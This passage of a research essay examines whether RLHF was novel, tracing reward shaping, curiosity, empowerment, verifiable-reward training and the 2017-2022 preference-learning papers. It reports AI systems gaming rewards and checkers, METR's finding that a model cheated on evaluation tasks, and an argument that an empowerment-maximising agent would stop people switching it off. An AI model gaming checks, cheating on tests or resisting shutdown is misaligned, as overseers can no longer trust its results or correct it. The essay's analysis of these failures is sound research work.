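Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any bonus of another form may make a worse policy look best. The only other safe change is to rescale the reward. Their result doesn't show how to choose the potential. The ideal Φ would be the true value of each state, which is what the agent is trying to learn. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots used simpler, direct bonuses, which don't guarantee that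 the best policy stays the same.

A more basic limitation for outer alignment is that the theorem guarantees only that the best policy under the original reward stays the best. If that reward is highest for the wrong behavior, the agent will still learn that behavior, and will learn it faster.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes such a case. In the game CoastRunners, players race boats round a course, and most people assume the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect success in the race and trained an agent to maximise it.

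The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to shaping, with the targets acting as a bonus that was not potential-based. That explanation fits the bicycle better. Randløv and Alstrøm added a faulty bonus to an existing goal, but according to OpenAI, the CoastRunners score contained no direct reward for the race, so there was none for a better bonus to preserve.

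The boat example also complicates Ngo's exception. A video game is as harmless a domain as Go, but this reward gave a bad result under ordinary training because the score did not define what the designers wanted, whereas Go's rules do. How precisely a reward specifies the aim seems to matter at least as much as how simple the domain is.

Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Knox and Stone's Mountain Car experiments suggest that this depends on the kind of feedback, since people's step-by-step rewards also led the cars to go in loops. But the feedback Clark and Amodei had in mind included judgments of whole episodes, and anyone who watches a whole race can see that the boat never finishes.

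*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a theoretical reason to doubt that a designer can prevent reward hacking by writing a more careful proxy. It calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. Over the full range of policies, including those that choose partly at random, this is possible only if one of the rewards is constant or the two amount to the same reward. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward can be pictured as a direction in the space of those frequencies. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Exceptions exist when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies.

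The same theorem covers learned reward models and handwritten scores, so it can't show that RLHF is better or worse than handwritten scoring. It does support Ngo's framing of the question, because if almost any imperfect proxy can go wrong somewhere, rewards can differ only in how soon an optimiser reaches the point where they fail.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

A designer who can't specify where the goal is can't write a potential function for it. Curiosity rewards the agent for encountering things it can't yet predict, which gives it something to learn from before it reaches the goal. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such rewards in 1991. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) made the idea work with video game images.

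Their agent predicts what it will see after each action, and the reward is the size of its error. Predicting every pixel would be very difficult and mostly beside the point, since leaves moving in the wind change many pixels and have nothing to do with the agent. So the agent also learns a reverse task: from two successive views, it has to work out which action came between them. That task requires only the features of the image that the agent's actions affect. The curiosity reward is the error in predicting those features, in essence

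r = ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ(s′) stands for the features of the next view and φ̂(s′) for the agent's prediction of them.

Pathak and colleagues tested curiosity on Super Mario Bros. and VizDoom, a three-dimensional shooting game. When the game rarely gave rewards, curious agents needed far fewer interactions to reach the goal. They also explored more efficiently when curiosity was their only reward, and what they learned on earlier levels helped them explore new ones faster.

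In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) then trained agents with curiosity as their only reward in 54 standard environments, including the Atari games. The agents did surprisingly well when judged by scores that played no part in their training. Untrained random features were enough for many of the games, although learned features seemed to carry over better to new levels of Mario.

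Burda and colleagues describe curiosity as closely aligned with the rewards that game designers had written. A likely reason is that people design games so that a player who does well sees new rooms and levels, while one who dies goes back to a familiar beginning. Nobody designs hospitals or warehouses that way, and the most surprising thing a robot could do there is seldom the most useful.

The best-known failure is the noisy television. If a maze contains a screen showing random static, a curious agent may stop exploring and watch it, because it can never learn to predict the next picture. Burda and colleagues report that rewards based on prediction have limits where outcomes are random. Suppose a new corridor gives a reward of 1 on the first visit and half as much on each later visit, as the agent learns what is there. The total reward from the corridor can never exceed 2. Suppose the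 agent can also flip a fair coin and predict the result, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best prediction is always 0.5, so the squared error, which is the reward, is always 0.25. From the fourth visit on, the corridor gives less reward than a coin flip, and after nine flips the coin has given more in total than the corridor ever will.

Pathak and colleagues' features filter out static that the agent can't affect, because it reveals nothing about the agent's actions, but they don't filter out a coin that the agent flips or a television with a remote control that brings up a random picture. In 1991, Schmidhuber had already suggested a different remedy, rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions rather than their error. The agent then gets no reward for flipping the coin, because practice doesn't make it any better at predicting the result.

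### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much control or influence an agent has. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives their definition:

Eₙ = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ)

A₁ to Aₙ are the agent's next n actions, and Oₙ is what it observes directly after them. I is the mutual information between the actions and the observation, which is the number of bits of information the observation gives about the actions. The maximum is taken over all the probability distributions from which the agent could draw its actions.

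*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) notes, quoting an earlier survey, that in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart. For example, an agent on a grid might be able to stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. Away from walls, its five actions lead to five different squares, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave it in place, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. In a cell with four walls, its empowerment is zero. In two steps, the agent can reach 13 squares from the open and 6 from the corner, which gives two-step empowerment of 3.70 and 2.58 bits.

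Taking the maximum makes a difference in the corner. An agent there that picks its five actions equally often stays put three times out of five, and the mutual information is only 1.37 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits if the agent favours the two moves that change its position, so that it ends up in each of the three squares equally often. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives a more extreme case with a hundred actions, of which 99 have the same result. Choosing evenly among all hundred yields less than 0.06 nats, while empowerment is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because the actions have only two possible results.

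An agent that maximises this quantity leaves corners and avoids dead ends, whatever its task turns out to be. Random static doesn't distract it, because its actions don't affect the static. But a remote control might distract it. If a hundred buttons each bring up a different still picture, the remote alone is worth log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, far more than the freedom to walk around.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* raises two other objections to empowerment: the designer has to pick the number of steps n arbitrarily, and two positions can have the same empowerment for every n even though one gives the agent more control over what happens along the way.

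A capable agent that maximises its own empowerment among people is a more serious problem. People who can lock a door or switch the agent off limit the futures it can reach, so it scores higher if it stops them from doing either. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent. Such an agent becomes more dangerous as it gets better at gaining empowerment, whereas a curious agent in front of a television would only waste its time more reliably if it got better at earning its reward.

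### Empowering the user

One response is to apply the formula to a person's actions instead of the assistant's own. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the influence of a person's actions on what happens later. It measures this influence using the person's actual behaviour rather than the maximum over all possible behaviour, which makes it much easier to estimate. Such an assistant might move an obstacle out of someone's way without first working out where the person is going. In simulation, the method beat earlier ones on simple grid tasks and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

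The paper proves that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, the person's empowerment sets a lower limit on how well the person does on average. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Real people's goals are not spread evenly. A cook has no use for a burnt kitchen, but the proof treats it as just as likely a goal as a clean one.

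Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to programming assistants. When a programmer types routine code, each next word is predictable and so says little about where the program is going. The assistant should write that part and stop where a real decision begins. To build training examples, they cut a program at a random point and kept the longest continuation that satisfied

−log π̂(continuation | text so far) < η

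where π̂ is the probability that a language model gives to the continuation and η is a threshold. The assistant then learned to produce exactly that much text. The programs came from another language model, which had attempted 4,138 competition problems, and no person rated anything.

In tests with a simulated programmer, the trained assistants raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 percent over ordinary fine-tuning. In a double-blind study, 18 people tried a trained assistant and an untrained one that stopped after 20 tokens. Fourteen said they would rather use the trained one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and people accepted 8.1 percent of them, compared with 6.2 percent. A smaller majority found its suggestions more relevant, but that difference could have been due to chance.

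This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the objective would hold up under optimisation pressure, because Ellis and colleagues fine-tuned on selected text and never trained a policy against an empowerment reward. One weakness has already appeared in simulation. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studied 106 layouts in which an assistant that empowered its user took options away from a bystander. Maximising the sum of both people's empowerment restored some of the bystander's options in 52 percent of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the user's reward.

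Some researchers now want to combine empowerment with human preferences. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a preference model, the kind of reward model that companies use to train assistants. The test used 360 prompts that invited replies likely to weaken a user's judgement, such as telling someone what to value. For each prompt, the study sampled several replies and kept the one the model scored highest. The model did not strongly favour disempowering replies. Even so, the paper suggests that ratings may mostly capture users' satisfaction in the moment, and it proposes training preference models to account for empowerment too.

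### Whether the comparison is fair

RLHF, curiosity and empowerment mostly had different purposes, though Ngo's comparison treats them as rival attempts at the same job. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, explains that empowerment's inventors wanted a measure that is local, universal and independent of any task. A task-independent reward can't specify what a designer wants done. Curiosity was mainly a way to explore where other rewards were rare or missing. Unsurprisingly, such rewards depart from a designer's wishes when strongly optimized, since they were never based on those wishes.

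Leike and colleagues separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. Human feedback teaches an agent what to achieve, and curiosity mostly helps it learn how. A designer can use both by adding a curiosity bonus to a reward based on people's comparisons.

Ngo's remark is accurate about what people had used, since Burda and colleagues did train agents on curiosity alone. Where nobody could write down a suitable reward, a designer before RLHF may have had few other options. But if RLHF improved on that, it did so by letting the designer express an aim at all, which is a different achievement from withstanding more optimisation. Comparing RLHF with a handwritten reward for the same task, such as the backflip, is the closer test.

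Habryka gains less from this than he might like, since the boat and the bicycle bear out his own concession about hard-coded rewards.

### Programmed checks for language models

Handwritten rewards have returned to the centre of language-model training since late 2022, when Ngo referred to them in the past tense. They are now used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and assigns the reward. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs tests.

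*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits the method with driving the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The method suits mathematics and code because each check takes little computation, a computer can run millions of them, and no rater has to follow the argument. There is also no learned reward model whose mistakes the policy could exploit. DeepSeek, a leading AI company based in China, gave this reason in 2025 for training its R1-Zero model with programmed rules. It had found that neural reward models may suffer from reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task) in large-scale training. For these tasks, DeepSeek considered handwritten rewards more robust than learned ones, the reverse of Ngo's ordering.

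The checker that *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* calls exact in mathematics and code is exact only about what it checks. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and a program can pass every test and still fail on untested inputs. Go has no such gap between passing the check and succeeding, because its rules define what counts as a win.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses what happens when a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. Training makes rewarded answers more likely, and an accepted wrong answer earns as much as a correct one. Suppose a model answers correctly 60 percent of the time, gives wrong answers that pass 5 percent of the time, and otherwise fails the check. Its average reward is 0.65. If training moves it to 50 percent correct and 40 percent wrong but accepted, the reward rises to 0.90 while the model gets worse at the task. The paper works out when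 training has this effect. It also finds that, in simple one-step decision problems, a correction based on audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

A checker's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, points out that developers usually measure how often a checker is right on behaviour that nobody has optimised against it. A checker used as a training reward has to be right on every kind of input the policy can find, which is harder. Training also shifts the policy towards the checker's mistakes, so a repair that works once may stop working after the next round.

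The damage is difficult to measure because for most tasks nobody has the true reward for each answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoided this problem by turning executable policy rules into a task for which a program could compute the exact reward. It then trained models on deliberately degraded checkers, each with one fault, and compared them with models trained on the exact reward. One checker that was too generous lowered the true reward in every repeated run, significantly in most, and a second generous checker lowered it more. The experiments used small models, with 4 billion parameters, and a single training method.

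When no program can check an answer, a developer has to use a grader that reads it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a language model to mark each answer against a list of criteria, and had a panel of stronger models mark the same answers. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, its marks rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and levelled off. When the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was the grader, its marks stayed close to the panel's. Even then, 15 to 28 percent of the criteria it newly credited during training had not been met, though this share did not grow.

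The two kinds of check can also fail when combined. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a set of tasks for AI agents, with a checker that is partly a program and partly a language model. When the developers used the checker as a training reward, an agent learned to produce output that overwhelmed the language model and made it pass wrong answers. Adding a check on style stopped this.

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks used for testing rather than training. METR uses the tasks to estimate a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over a hundred tasks, which take people between a few minutes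 and a day. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks then have no data, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Based on other benchmarks and the longer trend, it did not believe the model was far ahead of its rivals.

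These results show how much a programmed score can differ from the intended result when a capable model works on the task, since the highest estimate is over twenty times the lowest. To choose between the estimates, METR first had to decide what counts as cheating, which was a human judgement about what the tasks were for. The results don't show how the model came to behave this way, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often it does.

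## What the learned reward model added

Much of the disagreement over whether RLHF is novel comes from using "novel" in four senses. An idea can be new, known ideas can be combined into a new method, a known method can be shown for the first time to work at a useful scale, or a field can begin to use routinely something it had long ignored. Habryka's complaint about being told that RLHF was novel concerned the idea, whereas the best case for RLHF rests on its scale and the practice that grew out of it.

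### What its inventors claimed

The researchers who taught the simulated robot its backflip did not claim that their idea was new. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) write that defining a task by human feedback "fits within the paradigm of reinforcement learning", and that learning a reward function from the feedback and then optimising it "has been considered previously". They say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's, and their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), also acknowledges that others had explored learning from human feedback. If "novel" means a new idea, Habryka is right, and the researchers had acknowledged this five years before his complaint.

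Christiano and colleagues describe their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning systems, which train large neural networks by trial and error. Such a system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to reward it throughout would be "prohibitively expensive".

One run in the Atari experiments lasted 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. The computing cost about $25. The researchers estimated that 5,000 human judgements would take about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. At the same wage, paying someone to watch the whole run would cost about $6,700.

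### How the 2017 system works

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more reward from the current reward model.
2. The system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls it a tie, or says that the two are impossible to compare.
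3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so none has to wait for the others. The agent can keep practising on the latest version of the reward model while the person takes a break.

The reward model gives a number to each step of a clip. If the steps of the first clip add up to R₁ and those of the second to R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

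P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. Suppose R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 2. Then e³ is about 20.1 and e² about 7.4, so P is 20.1 / 27.5, or 73 percent. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to an Elo gap of about 174 points.

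Training raises the probability the model gives to the person's choices. The loss for each answer is −ln of the probability the model gave that answer. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if she picks the second, so a less probable answer changes the model more.

People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the choice is obvious, so the researchers assumed a 10 percent chance that the answer was random. This lowers the 73 percent to 71 and keeps every prediction between 5 and 95 percent. It also limits the effect of a single mistake. If the model rates one clip 10 points above the other and the person picks the lower-rated one by mistake, the loss is about 3 instead of about 10.

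The system trained an ensemble of reward models, usually three, each on a different random sample of people's answers. It put their outputs on a common scale and averaged them. To select pairs to show people, it drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues call this selection method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

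Nearly all of Knox and Stone's cars failed at a discount factor of 0.99, but Christiano and colleagues used that value for Atari and 0.995 for the robots. They could do so partly because they made every attempt the same length. They made this change to remove a hint about the task, since an attempt in the standard robot tasks ends when the robot falls over. With a fixed length, adding a constant to the reward for each step raises every policy's total by the same amount, so rewards that are too high overall give the agent no incentive to delay finishing.

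RLHF was a new method in the modest sense that most engineering is new, because its parts were mostly old. TAMER had already learned a model of the trainer, and preference-based reinforcement learning had already used comparisons. But Akrour's experiments were on small problems with at most four degrees of freedom, and the reward was a weighted sum of features a programmer had chosen. In 2017 the reward model was a neural network that, for Atari, worked from the images on the screen, and the robots had up to dozens of degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues also asked about short clips instead of whole attempts, so each answer took less work. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour had, for less than ten times as much human work.

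### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first tested the system on tasks that already had a handwritten reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure the results. To separate the method's limits from human error, they also ran versions in which a program answered the comparisons perfectly according to the hidden reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward, though its results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, it did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, since it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to high reward later.

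Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, for which human answers worked better. People were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped more than the handwritten reward's bonus for staying upright.

Those instructions bear on Habryka's point that RLHF does not specify when to press the button. For Hopper, a robot with one leg, the researchers told the contractors that its centre should move to the right, and that height should decide between clips that were about equal. For Atari, the contractors had to play each game for five minutes before judging it. Because the researchers knew what counted as success and told the judges, these experiments show that comparisons can convey a goal to a machine, but they did not test how to find the right goal.

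Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. Answers from the program brought the agent close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and eventually on Seaquest and Qbert, but never on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human answers usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg, who had co-written the paper, said more bluntly in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all".

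In the driving game Enduro, agents learned better from human feedback than from the game's own score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely finds out that overtaking earns points. The human judges shaped the agent's behaviour, as Skinner's trainers did, by rewarding any progress towards overtaking, which gave it something to learn from much earlier.

Each result with human feedback came from a single run, while the other curves averaged three or five runs, so small differences between the results from human feedback and those from the program's feedback mean little.

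The saving in human effort is easier to establish. Christiano and colleagues report that people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions. In an Atari run, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55 percent. The researchers estimate that the method reduced the amount of human interaction needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. The saving in working hours was smaller. At three to five seconds each, the comparisons took between five and eight hours, and watching the whole run would have taken 120 to 200 times as long.

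### The backflip against a handwritten reward

The backflip had no built-in reward. The Hopper robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. With the same settings, the researchers taught another robot to run on one leg, using 800 comparisons, and taught an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, using about 1,300. The Enduro agent kept pace much of the time but got confused when the background changed. The researchers gave the feedback themselves for all three behaviours.

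Christiano and colleagues write that it is "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for these behaviours. However, OpenAI did write one by hand for the backflip and published it in a footnote to its announcement. This reward multiplies the speed of the robot's backward rotation by a factor that grows with its height and, to a lesser extent, with how hard its joints work and how fast it moves backwards. It took two hours to write, and the robot learned to flip. OpenAI called the resulting backflip a lot less elegant than the one trained from human feedback.

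The handwritten formula has no term for looking graceful or landing upright. A person comparing two clips can take both into account without being able to write a formula for either. This is the strongest argument for the learned reward, and it fits Ngo's narrower reading of the outer alignment problem.

The comparison of the two flips is still a small piece of evidence. The OpenAI researchers who built the method judged the animations by eye. The difference in human time, one hour against two, is also small. The comparison shows which reward produced the better flip after ordinary training, but not which would have kept working longer if the researchers had continued optimising.

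### When the labels stop

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when a policy keeps training on a reward model that is no longer updated. They collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, when the agent still behaved more or less at random. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

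Leike, Martic and Legg explain that this happens because the agent, as it improves, reaches situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model has to estimate how good they are. If the estimate is too high, the agent learns to seek those situations out. In this case, the model gave a rally a higher reward than either winning or losing a point.

A person with a reward button would not have had this problem, because she would have seen the rallies and could have stopped rewarding them. The learned reward model saves labour by supplying rewards when she isn't watching, but its mistakes also go uncorrected during that time. The asynchronous loop therefore keeps sending people clips of what the agent does now. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to continue throughout training.

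### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Atari scores have little practical use, so in 2017 "useful scale" could only mean the scale of the most capable reinforcement learning systems. Applying the method to language models later made it useful for work that people wanted done.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a learned reward model to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. Raters picked the best of four possible continuations of a text. After 5,000 such choices, the model could write in a happier or more descriptive style. When the goal was descriptiveness, raters preferred its text to the original model's 86 percent of the time.

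Human judgement determined only part of the training objective. The raters judged style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They took the penalty from earlier work on generating music and dialogue.

Summaries went less well. With 60,000 choices, the model learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 98 percent of the time for news articles and 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers" because they skipped greetings and other preamble. Raters preferred the copied summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 percent of the time, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's selection. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and hadn't mentioned copying, and a rater can quickly check whether a sentence appears in the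 original. The model had learned what the raters rewarded, which was different from what the researchers wanted.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, changed how they worked with the raters. They trained the raters with detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and checked the raters' answers against their own. Raters and researchers then agreed on 77 percent of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. In the paper's best-known result, raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

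It is uncertain how much of that gain came from the reward model. Because the feedback took thousands of hours of labour, the researchers were unable to collect an equal amount of high-quality summaries for the imitating model to learn from, so some of the difference may reflect better data. The models trained on feedback also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their lead over imitation at 6.7 billion parameters.

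A separate reward model let researchers examine it on its own, which Kaufmann and colleagues count among the practical benefits of separating reward learning from policy training. Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on pairs of summaries in which one version had people's roles swapped, and it scored the correct version higher 97 percent of the time. But when a rater had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 63 percent of the time, whereas other people preferred it 76 percent of the time. The researchers could measure this bias towards length without first training a policy on the reward model.

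Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from summaries to the range of tasks OpenAI's customers requested. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. The researchers trained GPT-3 first to imitate the examples and then to score well on a reward model fitted to the rankings. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

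That comparison measures the whole procedure, including the imitation stage, so it doesn't show that the reward model produced all of the improvement. Ouyang and colleagues describe their work as "a direct application of RLHF" to a broad range of language tasks. They also say the models were aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

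The way feedback was collected changed between Hopper and InstructGPT. Ziegler and colleagues still collected it throughout training, at least for summaries, but found this hard to debug and the quality of people's judgements hard to control. Stiennon and colleagues collected judgements in large batches instead. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons were between outputs from models trained only by imitation, before any reinforcement learning.

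This looks risky given the evidence from Pong. The KL penalty partly replaces the continual feedback used in 2017. The asynchronous loop updated the reward model's data as the policy changed, while the penalty keeps the policy close to the data the reward model already has. Stiennon and colleagues give this as one of the penalty's two purposes, along with encouraging the model to keep exploring.

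RLHF was clearly new as a practice. Before 2017, researchers had trained small agents on human feedback in experiments. By 2022, OpenAI was using RLHF to train models for its customers, and Kaufmann and colleagues list later applications in image generation and robotics. This adoption shows that people found the method useful, but a field can adopt a method for reasons that have little to do with outer alignment. RLHF's novelty as a practice therefore doesn't refute Habryka's conclusion.

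### Whether it would have happened anyway

Explaining why he did the work, Christiano recalls that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if someone managed it. He expected simple versions to run into serious difficulties, because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But the remedies he had in mind also required AI to learn from such evaluations, and nobody could test the remedies until that worked.

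He had considered using a program instead of human judges for the first project. Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that real people would be more compelling. The experiment was partly meant to persuade, and the age of the idea did not matter for that purpose.

If Christiano remembers correctly, the 2017 paper deserves credit for giving researchers new evidence about what was possible. His account is one participant's memory of private conversations, and he has an obvious interest in the answer, but the paper's remark about prohibitive expense suggests that the worry was real at the time. His account also qualifies Habryka's statement that RLHF had been feasible for a long time. The paper used reinforcement learning algorithms from 2015 and 2016, so nobody could have built this particular system much earlier.

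Christiano also thinks RLHF was going to happen sooner or later, and there is some support for this. While Ziegler and colleagues were working on summaries, Böhm and colleagues independently learned a reward from human ratings of summaries and trained a model on it, though at a smaller scale. Ziegler and colleagues also cite earlier attempts to use human judgements as rewards in translation and dialogue.

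Habryka disagreed with Christiano, arguing that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline, apart from Anthropic, which he set aside because many of the same people worked there. He meant this as a criticism, since he thought the work had sped up dangerous competition. But he also claimed that RLHF was the most obvious thing to try and had long been feasible. If so, the most likely reason other laboratories had no pipeline is that the engineering was harder or less obviously worthwhile than he allows. The more certain it is that others would have developed RLHF, as Christiano holds, the less harm he did by developing it first, but the less credit he can claim for its existence.

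The remaining credit is for developing RLHF early, which Christiano says was valuable because it let people start sooner on the harder problems that come after it. By that standard, the size of the contribution depends on what people did with the extra time. Christiano had expected debate, and methods that break a hard question into easier ones, to start giving interesting results with a smaller version of GPT-3. He later put his underestimate of the necessary size at about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did not go well until larger models arrived, and he regards this as the best argument that alignment researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF.

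## Whether preference training of language models is reinforcement learning

Habryka called RLHF the most straightforward application of reinforcement learning he could imagine. Since ChatGPT came out, several machine learning researchers have made nearly the opposite complaint, that training a language model on human preferences hardly counts as reinforcement learning. If they are right, Habryka's description is wrong, though his conclusion may still be correct.

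### What makes a problem one of reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that learns by trial and error to keep a room at 70°F. At each step it turns the heater on or off and gets a reward that depends on the temperature. Its actions change the situations it meets later, because leaving the heater on warms the room. The reward for an action may come only some steps later, so the thermostat has to work out which action led to it, which is called credit assignment. Since the thermostat starts with no knowledge of heaters, it also has to explore, trying actions to see what happens.

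The usual language-model set-up is simpler than most reinforcement learning problems. The model gets a prompt from a list, writes one answer, and receives one score for the whole answer from a reward model. The answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The score comes as soon as the answer ends, so designers usually leave out discounting. The model also doesn't have to explore from scratch, because after pretraining it already writes plausible answers. Researchers call a one-step problem like this a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, because the player sees some context (the prompt), pulls one lever (the answer) and collects a payout (the score).

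One can still treat writing a response as a sequence of decisions by counting each token as an action and the text so far as the state. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that this changes nothing important. The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so the model learns nothing about a world outside its own text. The most common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, also doesn't estimate how much each token contributed to the reward. It samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. Before any rescaling, every token of the correct answer then gets +0.75 and every token of the wrong answers gets −0.25, even if the first half of a wrong answer was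 sound.

Samineni and colleagues show that, with some simplifications, GRPO amounts to repeated supervised learning on the model's own answers, in which the model learns to imitate the correct ones and avoid the wrong ones. A version they built that way did about as well as GRPO on arithmetic and number puzzles.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests, because many ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms also raise or lower the probability of the agent's own actions according to how well they turned out. COACH's rule for the TurtleBot has that form, even though a robot following a ball changes what it sees next. The stronger argument is that the problem has only one step, which is true.

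It also applies only to language models. In the 2017 experiments, each push of Hopper's leg changed the position from which it made the next push. RLHF began as reinforcement learning in the full sense and lost most of the features that distinguish reinforcement learning when researchers applied it to text.

### The objective and its solution

For a single prompt x and a starting model π₀, the usual objective with its KL penalty is

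J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer drawn from the policy π, and β is the penalty weight that Shlegeris's description calls λ. He gave the solution without a proof, but the proof is short. Take the policy

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

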